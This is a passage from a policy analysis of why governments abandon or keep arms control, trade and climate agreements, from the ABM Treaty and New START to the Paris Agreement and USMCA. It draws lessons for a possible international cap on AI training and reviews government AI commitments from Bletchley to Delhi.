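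Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, and Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day that "The reason we lost is the war." He meant the war with Iran and its effect on consumer prices, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). If leaving the deal helped bring about that war, voters did eventually punish the president who had left. But this was a policy effect, because they punished him for the consequences rather than the broken promise. They also did so eight years later, after re-electing him, which was far too late to have deterred the exit.

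Presidents may avoid leaving the agreements that voters would defend, so these cases can't show that leaving is always politically harmless. Bush chose a moment when his opponents were unwilling to fight, and an unpopular president in peacetime might have suffered more political damage.

### The landmine ban and a changed threat

No country had left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines before 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave six months' notice. All five border Russia, which never joined the ban and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Several of their defence ministers said that security in the region had fundamentally deteriorated since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

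Nearly every party agreed. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18 and Estonia's by 81 to 1. Humanitarian groups protested, but these governments faced no sanctions and no revolt at home. They are also among the world's more law-abiding states and had cared enough about the ban to destroy their stockpiles. In $V + P \ge G$, the gain from having mines ($G$) rose sharply, and voters shared in it.

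The threat from Russia does not fully explain who left, because Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the mine ban. Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, so mines would be less useful there. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the ban, so its politicians may have taken more pride in it. One country is weak evidence, but it suggests that reputation can matter when the threat is moderate.

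The ban's exit rule may have encouraged early departures. A state that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over, so a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war when it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the ban, which the treaty does not allow. Finke notes that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar exit rule. An AI agreement that stops members from leaving during a crisis would probably lead nervous members to leave beforehand.

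### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles, submarines and aircraft, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). The treaty allowed one extension. Trump's first administration left office without agreeing to it, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. Biden and Putin then extended it for five years. If the expiry date had fallen three weeks earlier, New START would probably have ended in 2021.

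In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that he also promised to keep to the treaty's caps, and that the Biden administration did the same. Two hostile governments thus continued to observe the caps even though they could no longer inspect each other's arsenals. Russia may not have complied fully. In January 2025 the US government assessed that it might have exceeded the cap of 1,550 warheads during 2024, according to *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford.

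Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump called this a "good idea" but let the treaty expire on February 5, 2026, and said he wanted a better one. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, American officials complained that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

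The remaining commitment is a promise by one side that depends on the other side's restraint. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, told senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could if both began to expand their arsenals. That gives Washington some reason to hold back even without a treaty. But neither side can count the other's warheads on site, so a false suspicion could end the arrangement as easily as a real breach.

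Nobody had replaced the treaty by December. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says there are still no negotiations with Russia or China. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China rejects three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

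Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions calling for a successor to New START, but no visible punishment followed when the treaty expired. A lapse also gives voters little to be angry about, since the president broke no rule and did not have to announce a withdrawal. Finke's five-year AI agreement would also risk lapsing without punishment. The American complaint about China resembles Finke's worry about outsiders catching up.

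### What keeps the survivors going

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal and gone through with it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which were among the countries most likely to break the treaty, never joined.

Partner states, rather than public opinion, keep South Korea in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In polls, around 70 percent of South Koreans say that their country should have its own nuclear weapons, so a government that left the treaty might be popular at first. But it would risk trade sanctions and the loss of its reactor fuel and its alliance with the United States. This lock-in would weaken if South Koreans stopped believing that the United States would defend them.

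Even Iran was still a member of the NPT in late 2026, after two rounds of bombing. Mohsen Rezaei, a senior security official, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua. Some lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). By staying, Iran can still threaten to leave, and it keeps the diplomatic support of Russia and China, which both voted against reporting it to the Security Council. But it also keeps inspectors away from the bombed sites, so its membership gives other countries no assurance about what is in them.

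The nuclear test moratorium has a much weaker legal basis. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Yet as of late 2025, the United States had not conducted a nuclear explosion since September 1992. Its informal moratorium had by then lasted longer than the ABM Treaty (30 years) and the INF Treaty (31 years). Between 1999 and 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear bomb.

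More than 300 monitoring stations help sustain the moratorium on nuclear testing by detecting explosions, and they picked up even North Korea's first small test. The United States, the country most able to end the moratorium, also has a reason to preserve it. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so China would probably learn more if everyone resumed testing. A cap on AI training could also appeal to the leading country, but only while the cap preserved its lead, and better algorithms might let a rival catch up without exceeding the cap.

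The moratorium also came with a well-funded alternative for the American weapons laboratories, which had an obvious interest in testing. When testing stopped, the government gave them supercomputers, giant lasers and billions of dollars a year to maintain the warheads without it. The laboratories did not become enthusiasts for the treaty, and their directors' hesitant testimony in 1999 helped its opponents in the Senate, but they have not led a campaign to resume testing.

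This is the best example of coalition lock-in among these cases. A government that wanted AI labs to accept a cap could similarly pay them for work the cap allowed, such as safety research or making smaller models more useful. The payments would have to compete with what the labs could earn by breaking the cap, and AI is far more profitable than nuclear testing was.

The moratorium is now under strain. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, and in October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

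### Which explanation fits?

There are four competing explanations for why a country abandoned an arms control agreement: its interests had changed, it could cheat without others seeing, the agreement had no strong domestic defenders, or a new coalition had taken power. The answers below are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Case | Interests had changed | Could cheat unseen | Strong domestic defenders | New coalition |
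|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, germ weapons | No | Yes | No | No |
| North Korea, NPT | Unclear | No | No | No |
| US, ABM Treaty | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Russia, INF Treaty | Yes | For some years | No | No |
| US, INF Treaty | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US, Iran deal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Five border states, landmines | Yes | No | No | Not decisive |
| US, New START | Partly | No | No | Yes |
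| US, test moratorium (kept) | No | No | Some | Several times |

Weak verification explains the Soviet case and part of the Russian one, but it explains little about the others. The Iran deal had excellent inspections, and the countries that left openly had no need to hide what they were doing.

A new coalition is not enough to end an agreement, because the test moratorium outlasted several changes of party in the White House. New presidents did not always create the motive to leave, either. American interests had begun to shift before Bush took office. Clinton signed a law in 1999 that made it national policy to build a missile defence, and the Senate had passed a version of it by 97 to 3. Bush changed how the conflict between missile defence and the ABM Treaty ended. He withdrew, although Russia had been willing to amend the treaty to allow American tests, according to the Arms Control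 Association's *The U.S. Decision to Withdraw From the ABM Treaty*. The Iran deal is the clearest case of a leader making the difference, because Iran was complying and the threat had not grown, but the new president judged the same bargain differently.

Every failed agreement in the table lacked domestic defenders, but this is weaker evidence of their importance than it seems. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit also has few organised defenders, and it has survived because hardly anyone has wanted to put nuclear weapons there. Defenders seem to matter only once a government is tempted to leave an agreement.

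Arms control may attract few organised supporters because its treaties face too little opposition. Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that treaties adopted without a fight are fragile because no interest group has had to organise on their behalf. Nzelibe's cases come from trade, investment and the International Criminal Court, but the Senate's votes on arms control fit the argument well. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and no organised group prevented the exit from either. This complicates the suggestion that the two-thirds rule makes American treaties durable by screening out divisive ones, because the screening may also remove the conflict that would have given a treaty committed supporters.

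The landmine ban fits another part of Nzelibe's argument, that states accept some treaties easily because they expect the burden to fall on others. Several European governments gave up mines when they did not expect to need them, and reconsidered when that changed. Many countries with no frontier AI industry could sign a cap on training for the same reason, expecting it to restrict only others.

The Iran deal is the exception. American politicians fought bitterly over it, and the United States still withdrew within three years because the groups that fought hardest opposed it. A political fight strengthens an agreement only if the winners would lose something lasting if it were abandoned.

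Finke instead counts the disputed withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT as a reason to omit exit clauses where possible. These cases give only weak support for that. The Soviet Union and Russia both cheated when they could have withdrawn lawfully. Without an exit clause, the United States might have broken the ABM Treaty by testing its missile shield. The clause at least gave Russia six months' warning.

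## Trade and climate agreements under new governments

Trade agreements have many organised defenders at home, including exporters, farmers and manufacturers that rely on foreign parts, whereas most of the arms control agreements had few. Some companies now profit from climate policy too. Trade and climate agreements are therefore a better test of whether coalition lock-in can hold when a government hostile to them takes office.

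### In and out of the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. The main dates in the American record come partly from 21st Century Chronicle and partly from official UN notices:

| Date | President | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2016 | Barack Obama | The agreement took effect, with the US as a member |
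| June 2017 | Donald Trump | Announced that the US would leave |
| November 4, 2020 | Donald Trump | The exit took effect |
| February 19, 2021 | Joe Biden | The US became a member again |
| January 27, 2025 | Donald Trump | Gave notice a second time |
| January 27, 2026 | Donald Trump | The second exit took effect |
| February 27, 2026 | Donald Trump | Gave notice of leaving the UN climate convention |

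The United States took more than three years to leave the Paris Agreement the first time and one year the second time, though the rules were the same. A member can't give notice until the agreement has applied to it for three years, and its exit takes effect a year after it gives notice, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). Those periods add up to the length of a presidential term, and the agreement took effect four days before the 2016 election, so the United States had to remain a member for nearly all of Trump's first term. It was then outside for only 107 days. By 2025 the three years had passed, so only the one-year notice period applied.

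The withdrawal clause protects an agreement best when a country joins just before a hostile government takes over. If the waiting period restarts when a country rejoins, as the wording suggests, a president who rejoined in early 2029 would bind mainly their own administration, while one who rejoined in December 2032 would bind the next president for a full term. An AI agreement could restart the waiting period every year unless a member objected, so that a new government would inherit several years of membership whenever it took office.

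Trump said in June 2017 that the United States would immediately stop carrying out the Paris Agreement, and it did, although it was still legally a member.

In January 2026 Trump went further and ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations and treaties, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). One was the 1992 UN climate convention, which a country must belong to before it can join the Paris Agreement. That exit takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the United States was still a party in December 2026.

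### Can a president leave and return alone?

A president might need the Senate's consent to leave the climate convention, to rejoin it, or both, because the Senate approved it. In Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*, Michael Gerrard, an environmental lawyer at Columbia University, says both questions are unsettled.

Nevitt and Patel apply to the withdrawal a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. A president who defies Congress has the weakest legal position, while one who acts when Congress has been silent is in a "zone of twilight". Opponents of the withdrawal could cite the Senate's 1992 vote and the money Congress has since spent on the convention's work. The government could answer that a vote from 1992 does not show what Congress wants now. Nevitt and Patel think the government has the stronger argument,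 because Congress has passed nothing to forbid the exit.

A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). No president has tested the law, but the Justice Department's lawyers objected even to a waiting period for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, so a president determined to leave NATO might reject this law too.

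The law professor Jean Galbraith sees three ways for the United States to rejoin the convention. A president could ask the Senate to vote again, treat the convention as an executive agreement, or rely on the consent the Senate gave in 1992. Nevitt and Patel consider the last option the most likely and the easiest to defend, since the Senate did not limit its consent to a single period of membership. Congress could prevent this by cancelling the 1992 consent. Otherwise, a president who took office in January 2029 could return the country to the convention after 90 days and to the Paris Agreement 30 days later.

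If a president can rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote, supporters of an AI treaty would need to win the support of two-thirds of the Senate only once. But an easy return makes an exit look less serious, which could reduce the political penalty for leaving. Four years outside an AI agreement might also do more damage than four years outside a climate agreement, since the country would return with any models its labs had built while it was out.

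### What the other members did

The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement. The only other countries outside it are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*, and those three never finished joining. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in January 2026 that all other nations were "stepping forward together", according to UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026). That overstated their progress, since fewer than a third of members had filed their new emissions plans by September 2025. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected people to judge the November climate conference mainly by who filled the space the United States had left.

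The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was harder to keep together, probably because it set binding emissions targets for developed countries. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The European Union saved it by persuading Russia to ratify it, but Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused new targets for the years after 2012. All three objected that the largest emitters had no binding targets. Countries may have stayed in the Paris Agreement mostly because it requires so little of them.

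In 2017, large American companies, including ExxonMobil and Apple, urged Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement. But the agreement placed no direct obligations on them, so they had little to lose when he announced that the US would withdraw.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created supporters with more at stake by giving tax credits for clean energy. Most of the new factories went to districts with Republican representatives, which should have given the credits defenders in both parties. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. But the following July, Congress cut short the credits for wind and solar power and ended those for electric cars, and only two House Republicans broke with their party to vote against the bill. Clean energy companies kept the credits for nuclear power and battery storage mostly intact.

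### Why industry defended the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The most important of these chemicals were CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and none has left.

American chemical companies fought limits on CFCs for about a decade. DuPont, which made roughly a quarter of the world's supply, changed its position in 1986. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans and looked likely to go further, so American producers preferred international rules that would also bind their European rivals. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and the company could hope to sell substitutes. These cost more, so customers would buy them only if they had to give up CFCs. Once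 companies had built factories for the substitutes, they would have lost money if cheap CFCs had returned.

The Montreal Protocol also locked countries in through trade. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, the protocol bans trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and negotiators set a minimum number of participants for it to take effect. Each country that joined left a smaller market for those outside. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner (2015), who found that early joiners caused other countries to join. Developing countries had a longer deadline, and from 1990 a fund paid for their switch away from CFCs. China and India then joined too.

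Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could use a similar rule to keep its technical limits up to date.

Protecting the ozone layer was an unusually easy problem. Few companies made CFCs, and the substitutes did nearly the same job. The US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates implied that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, mainly by preventing skin cancer deaths. It therefore had little temptation to cheat, and $V + P \ge G$ held almost regardless of the penalty. Limiting fossil fuels is far more expensive because they supply most of the world's energy, and a ban on trading goods made with them would stop most trade. Barrett and Dannenberg note that no climate agreement so far has a link to trade, though an early draft of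 the Paris Agreement listed ways to include one.

The industry's support lasted into Trump's presidency. Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. American chemical and air-conditioning companies had newer substitutes to sell and lobbied for a law to phase HFCs down. Trump signed it in December 2020, a few weeks after the first US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect. The law was part of a huge spending bill, so signing it is weak evidence of his own views. Still, his government accepted one climate rule that industry wanted while leaving an agreement that few companies depended on.

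Detection also worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

A few companies dominate the market for advanced AI chips, which makes it usefully similar to the market for CFCs. But a lab cannot yet replace its most powerful models with safe ones that earn as much. The leading labs would have more reason to want everyone to follow the rules if they developed safety methods that their rivals had to buy or copy.

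### The Pacific pact that went on without the United States

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2016. Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, before the agreement took effect. The remaining members then concluded a new agreement that kept most of the original provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026).

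After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the remaining countries could not bring the original agreement into force, because it needed ratification by countries that produced at least 85 percent of the group's output and the United States alone produced about 60 percent. Japan led the effort to write a replacement, which took effect in December 2018 after six countries had ratified it. The replacement suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, such as longer protection for some medicines. Britain joined in 2024. An AI agreement with a similar threshold would let the leading AI country block it from taking effect. Negotiators could instead decide beforehand what the other countries would do if that country withdrew.

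The US Chamber of Commerce and the main farm organisations had supported the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, while labour unions had opposed it. By 2016 both major parties' presidential candidates opposed it too. No American exporter had built a business on the agreement's lower tariffs, so its supporters were defending expected profits rather than existing ones. In 2019 Trump made a separate deal with Japan that gave American farmers much of the access they had expected from the agreement. This removed some of the pressure to rejoin, and Biden did not do so.

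### What businesses saved in North America

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had been in force since 1994, and companies had built supply chains around it. Trump called it a disaster and repeatedly threatened to leave. In April 2017 he came close to giving notice of withdrawal, but his agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, showed him a map of the areas that would suffer most, many of which had voted for him. The leaders of Canada and Mexico also phoned him, and Trump agreed to renegotiate. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress warned that withdrawal would have "devastating economic consequences". Others urged Trump to consider leaving if the talks failed.

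The result was the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. It kept most trade duty-free and was similar to NAFTA, according to *The US, Canada and Mexico begin bumpy negotiations* (Wiseman, 2026). House Democrats demanded stronger rules on labour, the environment, enforcement and access to medicines before they would support it. The agreement then passed the House by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. This is what Nzelibe's argument about political conflict would predict, since both parties had fought over the agreement and won something from it.

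NAFTA's supporters could not save its open-ended term. American negotiators first proposed that its replacement, the USMCA, expire after five years. Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that this would discourage investment, according to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026). The three governments settled on a 16-year term, with a review in the sixth year at which they could extend the agreement for another 16 years.

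### Tariffs inside a free trade agreement

Trump had already shown that he could impose tariffs without leaving NAFTA. In 2018 he put tariffs on steel and aluminium from Canada and Mexico on grounds of national security, and both countries retaliated. He lifted the tariffs in May 2019, when he needed Congress to approve NAFTA's replacement, the USMCA. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose committee handled trade, had said that the agreement would not pass while the tariffs remained. In side letters to the USMCA, the United States promised to wait at least 60 days after any new national security measure before applying tariffs to Canada or Mexico, to allow time for negotiation.

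In 2025 Trump reimposed tariffs on Canadian and Mexican steel and aluminium and added tariffs on cars. Lawyers dispute whether these comply with the USMCA. He also used emergency powers to put tariffs on other goods, starting at 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026, *The Supreme Court Update*). Within days, after American carmakers complained, he exempted goods that met the USMCA's rules.

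The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, in cases brought by small importers. The importers won because the emergency law did not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026), not because the tariffs broke a promise to Canada or Mexico. Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a general 10 percent tariff and again exempted goods that met the USMCA's rules (DLA Piper, 2026). BMO noted in July that these goods were still exempt from the general tariffs.

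That exemption did not protect Canada from targeted tariffs. In July 2026 Trump invoked a 1930 law that no president had used to impose tariffs, according to CSIS's *Understanding President Trump’s New Tariffs on Canadian Imports*. He accused Canada of discriminating against American cars, dairy and alcohol. Some provinces had stopped selling American alcohol in response to his 2025 tariffs. The new 50 percent tariffs covered nearly $20 billion of annual imports, including goods that met the agreement's rules, according to *President Trump Imposes New 50% Tariffs on Certain Canadian Imports* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. They took effect on August 22, and Canada announced retaliation against American goods of about the same value, Baker McKenzie reports.

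Retaliation seems to have worked better in 2019, when Congress could withhold approval of a trade agreement Trump wanted. In 2026 he had no trade agreement waiting for a vote, and the tariffs were still in place in November.

### The 2026 review

The first review of the USMCA took place on July 1, 2026. Canada and Mexico wanted to extend it for another 16 years, but the United States declined to renew it in its current form. The agreement stays in force until 2036, and the three governments must now review it every year unless they agree to extend it. Any member can leave with six months' notice.

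Trump had negotiated the agreement himself in his first term and boasted about it, so he should have faced the full audience cost for turning against it. But declining to extend it broke no rule, and he could present the decision as a search for a better deal.

American businesses mostly wanted to keep the agreement. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress in December 2025 that those he had consulted were largely supportive but wanted improvements (EY, 2025). After the review, some industry groups and members of Congress praised both the agreement and Trump's refusal to renew it (Congressional Research Service, companion report also titled *USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). In August a group of House members wrote to Greer to "strongly support" his efforts to secure a "high-quality extension" (Office of Rep. Barrett, 2026). Lobbyists and politicians who need a president's goodwill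 may find it safer to ask for improvements than to accuse him of endangering the agreement.

Brookings judges that the USMCA review followed the rules but became mixed with other issues, such as tariffs, migration and drug trafficking, that governments could have discussed elsewhere. Every annual review now gives the United States another chance to use the agreement's future as leverage. The United States also negotiated separately with its partners. It resumed talks with Mexico in July without Canada, according to KSL's *US, Mexico resume USMCA trade talks*.

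*Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reports that by mid-November the United States, Canada and Mexico had still not agreed to extend the USMCA. Mexico's president said her negotiators were "very far along". Canada's chief negotiator with the United States told a parliamentary committee that Canada should prepare for a deal that did not restore fully tariff-free trade. Democrats have said ending the trade war with Canada will be a priority when they take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto a bill to remove the tariffs.

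The 16-year term has still been useful, because it left ten years between the American refusal and the agreement's expiry. Under Finke's proposed five-year cap on AI training, a refusal to renew at the end of the term would leave no time before expiry. An AI agreement could hold its renewal vote several years before it expires, so that members have time to persuade a reluctant government or wait for its successor.

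### When an institution survives its most powerful member

*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) examines 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States turned away from an international agreement or organisation. They include formal exits, complete cuts in funding, and agreements that the United States signed but did not ratify. The paper counts an institution as resilient if its membership, its members' commitment and its regular meetings all held steady or grew over the following ten years, or over the years available for recent cases.

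About 65 percent of the institutions were resilient. Organisations did better than agreements, at 80 percent compared with 55 percent. A statistical model then estimated how much each of these features changed an institution's chance of being resilient, with the others held constant:

| Feature | Change in the chance of resilience (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One more powerful state among the remaining members | +2.5 |
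| The US is essential to the task, or undermines the institution from outside | −29 |
| One unit more on an index of precise rules, staff, monitoring and enforcement | +38 |
| The institution deals with human rights | +28 |

Each additional powerful state raises the estimated chance only slightly, but going from none to the largest number in the data raises it by 62 points. These states can replace lost money, put pressure on members that break the rules, and gain influence by taking over. Staff can also help by raising funds and defending the institution in public.

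The Iran nuclear deal decayed because the United States not only left it but also punished companies that traded with Iran. By contrast, members of the Paris Agreement went on to strengthen its provisions, and the United States did little to stop them during Trump's first term.

These results need some caution because Heinkelmann-Wild decided whether the United States was essential partly from news reports and expert opinions on whether cooperation could still work without it. Those sources may have been more pessimistic about institutions that were already failing, which would exaggerate the effect. The measure of commitment to an agreement is also generous because it is based on whether countries publicly rejected the rules, not whether they obeyed them. The Paris Agreement can therefore count as resilient while many of its members miss their targets.

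An agreement to limit AI would probably start at a disadvantage. The United States leads in AI, so its exit would remove much of the agreement's purpose, and few other countries could take over the leadership. A well-staffed inspectorate might help the agreement survive, given the finding that strong institutions fare better. But Bang-Jensen's evidence suggests that states are more likely to leave treaties with precise rules and outside authorities. Both findings could be true if such rules push some members out but give the others more reason to stay.

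### Ended, continued or breached

The defenders of each agreement saved something, but seldom everything they wanted:

| Agreement | Main defenders | What they saved | What they could not save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Other members, US states, some large companies | The agreement among everyone else | American membership |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemical and cooling companies | Full membership and tighter limits | Little of importance |
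| Trans-Pacific Partnership | Japan and other members, US exporters | A replacement without the US | American membership |
| NAFTA | Farmers, manufacturers, members of Congress | Most duty-free trade, in a new agreement | The open-ended term |
| USMCA | Canada, Mexico, much of US business | Exemption from general tariffs | Early renewal, and free trade in some goods |

The original Trans-Pacific Partnership ended because it could not take effect without the United States, and few Americans yet depended on it. Its replacement survived because the other countries still gained from trading with one another and Japan was willing to lead. The Paris Agreement also continued without the United States, but it required less sacrifice from the countries that stayed.

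The USMCA continued in name because leaving it would have hurt farmers, carmakers and other groups in Trump's coalition all at once. Tariffs on selected goods hurt fewer of these groups and helped some, such as steel producers. Coalition lock-in therefore protected membership better than the rules. A government that finds leaving an agreement too politically damaging can instead break the parts with the weakest defenders.

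Breaching a cap on AI training without leaving the agreement would be especially dangerous. A tariff on $20 billion of goods leaves most trade between the United States and Canada intact, but a single model far above the cap could defeat the agreement's purpose. Canada could respond to American tariffs with its own, but countries that responded to an oversized model by training their own would make the danger worse. Members of an AI agreement would need a different penalty, such as the loss of a deposit or of access to chips, and it would have to apply to serious breaches as well as formal exit.

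## What happened to governments' AI commitments

Most of the commitments governments have made on AI are political declarations, so a new leader can drop them without breaking any law. Hardly anyone has built a business that depends on them, whereas farmers and carmakers had built businesses on North American free trade by the time a president threatened it.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments held four world summits on AI between 2023 and 2026, starting at Bletchley Park in England:

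| Summit | Who signed | What they promised | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To identify AI's risks together and develop policies to match | Nothing specific |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To propose thresholds for severe risk, ideally before the next summit | Whether the thresholds appeared |
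| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Nothing specific |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | To support voluntary projects that spread AI's benefits | Nothing specific |

At Seoul, ministers said they would work out when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and no government seems to have suffered for missing the target. With 27 countries sharing the blame, it would have been hard to single one out. (Companies made a parallel promise at Seoul to set thresholds of their own.)

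Voters replaced the governments of both Britain and the United States between the Seoul and Paris summits, and both new governments then refused to sign the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, while the British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not cover national security enough. So only the American refusal looks like a new coalition rejecting the purpose of the summits. Britain's new Labour government still did little for that purpose. It had promised to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but according to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, it concentrated on attracting American investment instead.

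The United States signed again in Delhi, where the declaration contained no binding commitments. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the same summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. By number of signatures, Delhi was the most successful of the four summits, although governments were asked to do less there than in Seoul.

The Bletchley summit left behind some projects with staff and budgets. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit, and governments commissioned a regular scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's second edition came out in time for the Delhi summit, after the politics of the summits had changed almost completely.

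### What a new American president dropped

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required more than any of these declarations. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, companies had to tell the government about training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Chatham House says the order imposed "minimal binding constraints" on development, which is fair, because companies could train any model as long as they reported it. The reports would still have made it easier to detect a breach of any later limit.

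Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it, so he was keeping a promise to his own voters. He faced no visible political penalty. Few people had a financial reason to defend the order, partly because the Commerce Department never finished its proposed rule on regular reporting.

The Biden administration tried again to bind its successor in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It issued a rule that divided countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips and attached security conditions to large data centres abroad. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mattes's theory predicts that a departing government will want to constrain its successor, but this one acted too late to create a group that would lose from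 the rule's repeal.

The safety institute fared better. Congress had never written it into law, so the new government could have closed it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept testing American models for dangerous abilities in cooperation with the labs, and began publishing critical evaluations of Chinese ones. Britain had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name that February, and also kept it running.

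Both institutes survived a change of governing party by doing work the new governments wanted. The American one gave labs a single federal office to deal with, whereas Biden's reporting rules had only given them a duty. It also gave officials evidence to use in the competition with China. The institutes were also cheap to keep. Chatham House notes that Britain's started with £100 million for two years, less than the major private labs spend in a week. Their survival doesn't show that an expensive inspectorate with the power to stop a training run would survive too.

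### One Chinese leader and two American presidents

The talks between the United States and China are a cleaner test of how a change of leader affects commitments, because Xi Jinping led China throughout. The Biden and Xi governments held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and never announced a second. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made their statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

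The dialogue then had to start again. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that in September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry called that month's discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

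The leaders approved the incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. They also agreed to accelerate work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on contact between working-level officials suggested an effort to make the relationship stable for longer. Trump, however, said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

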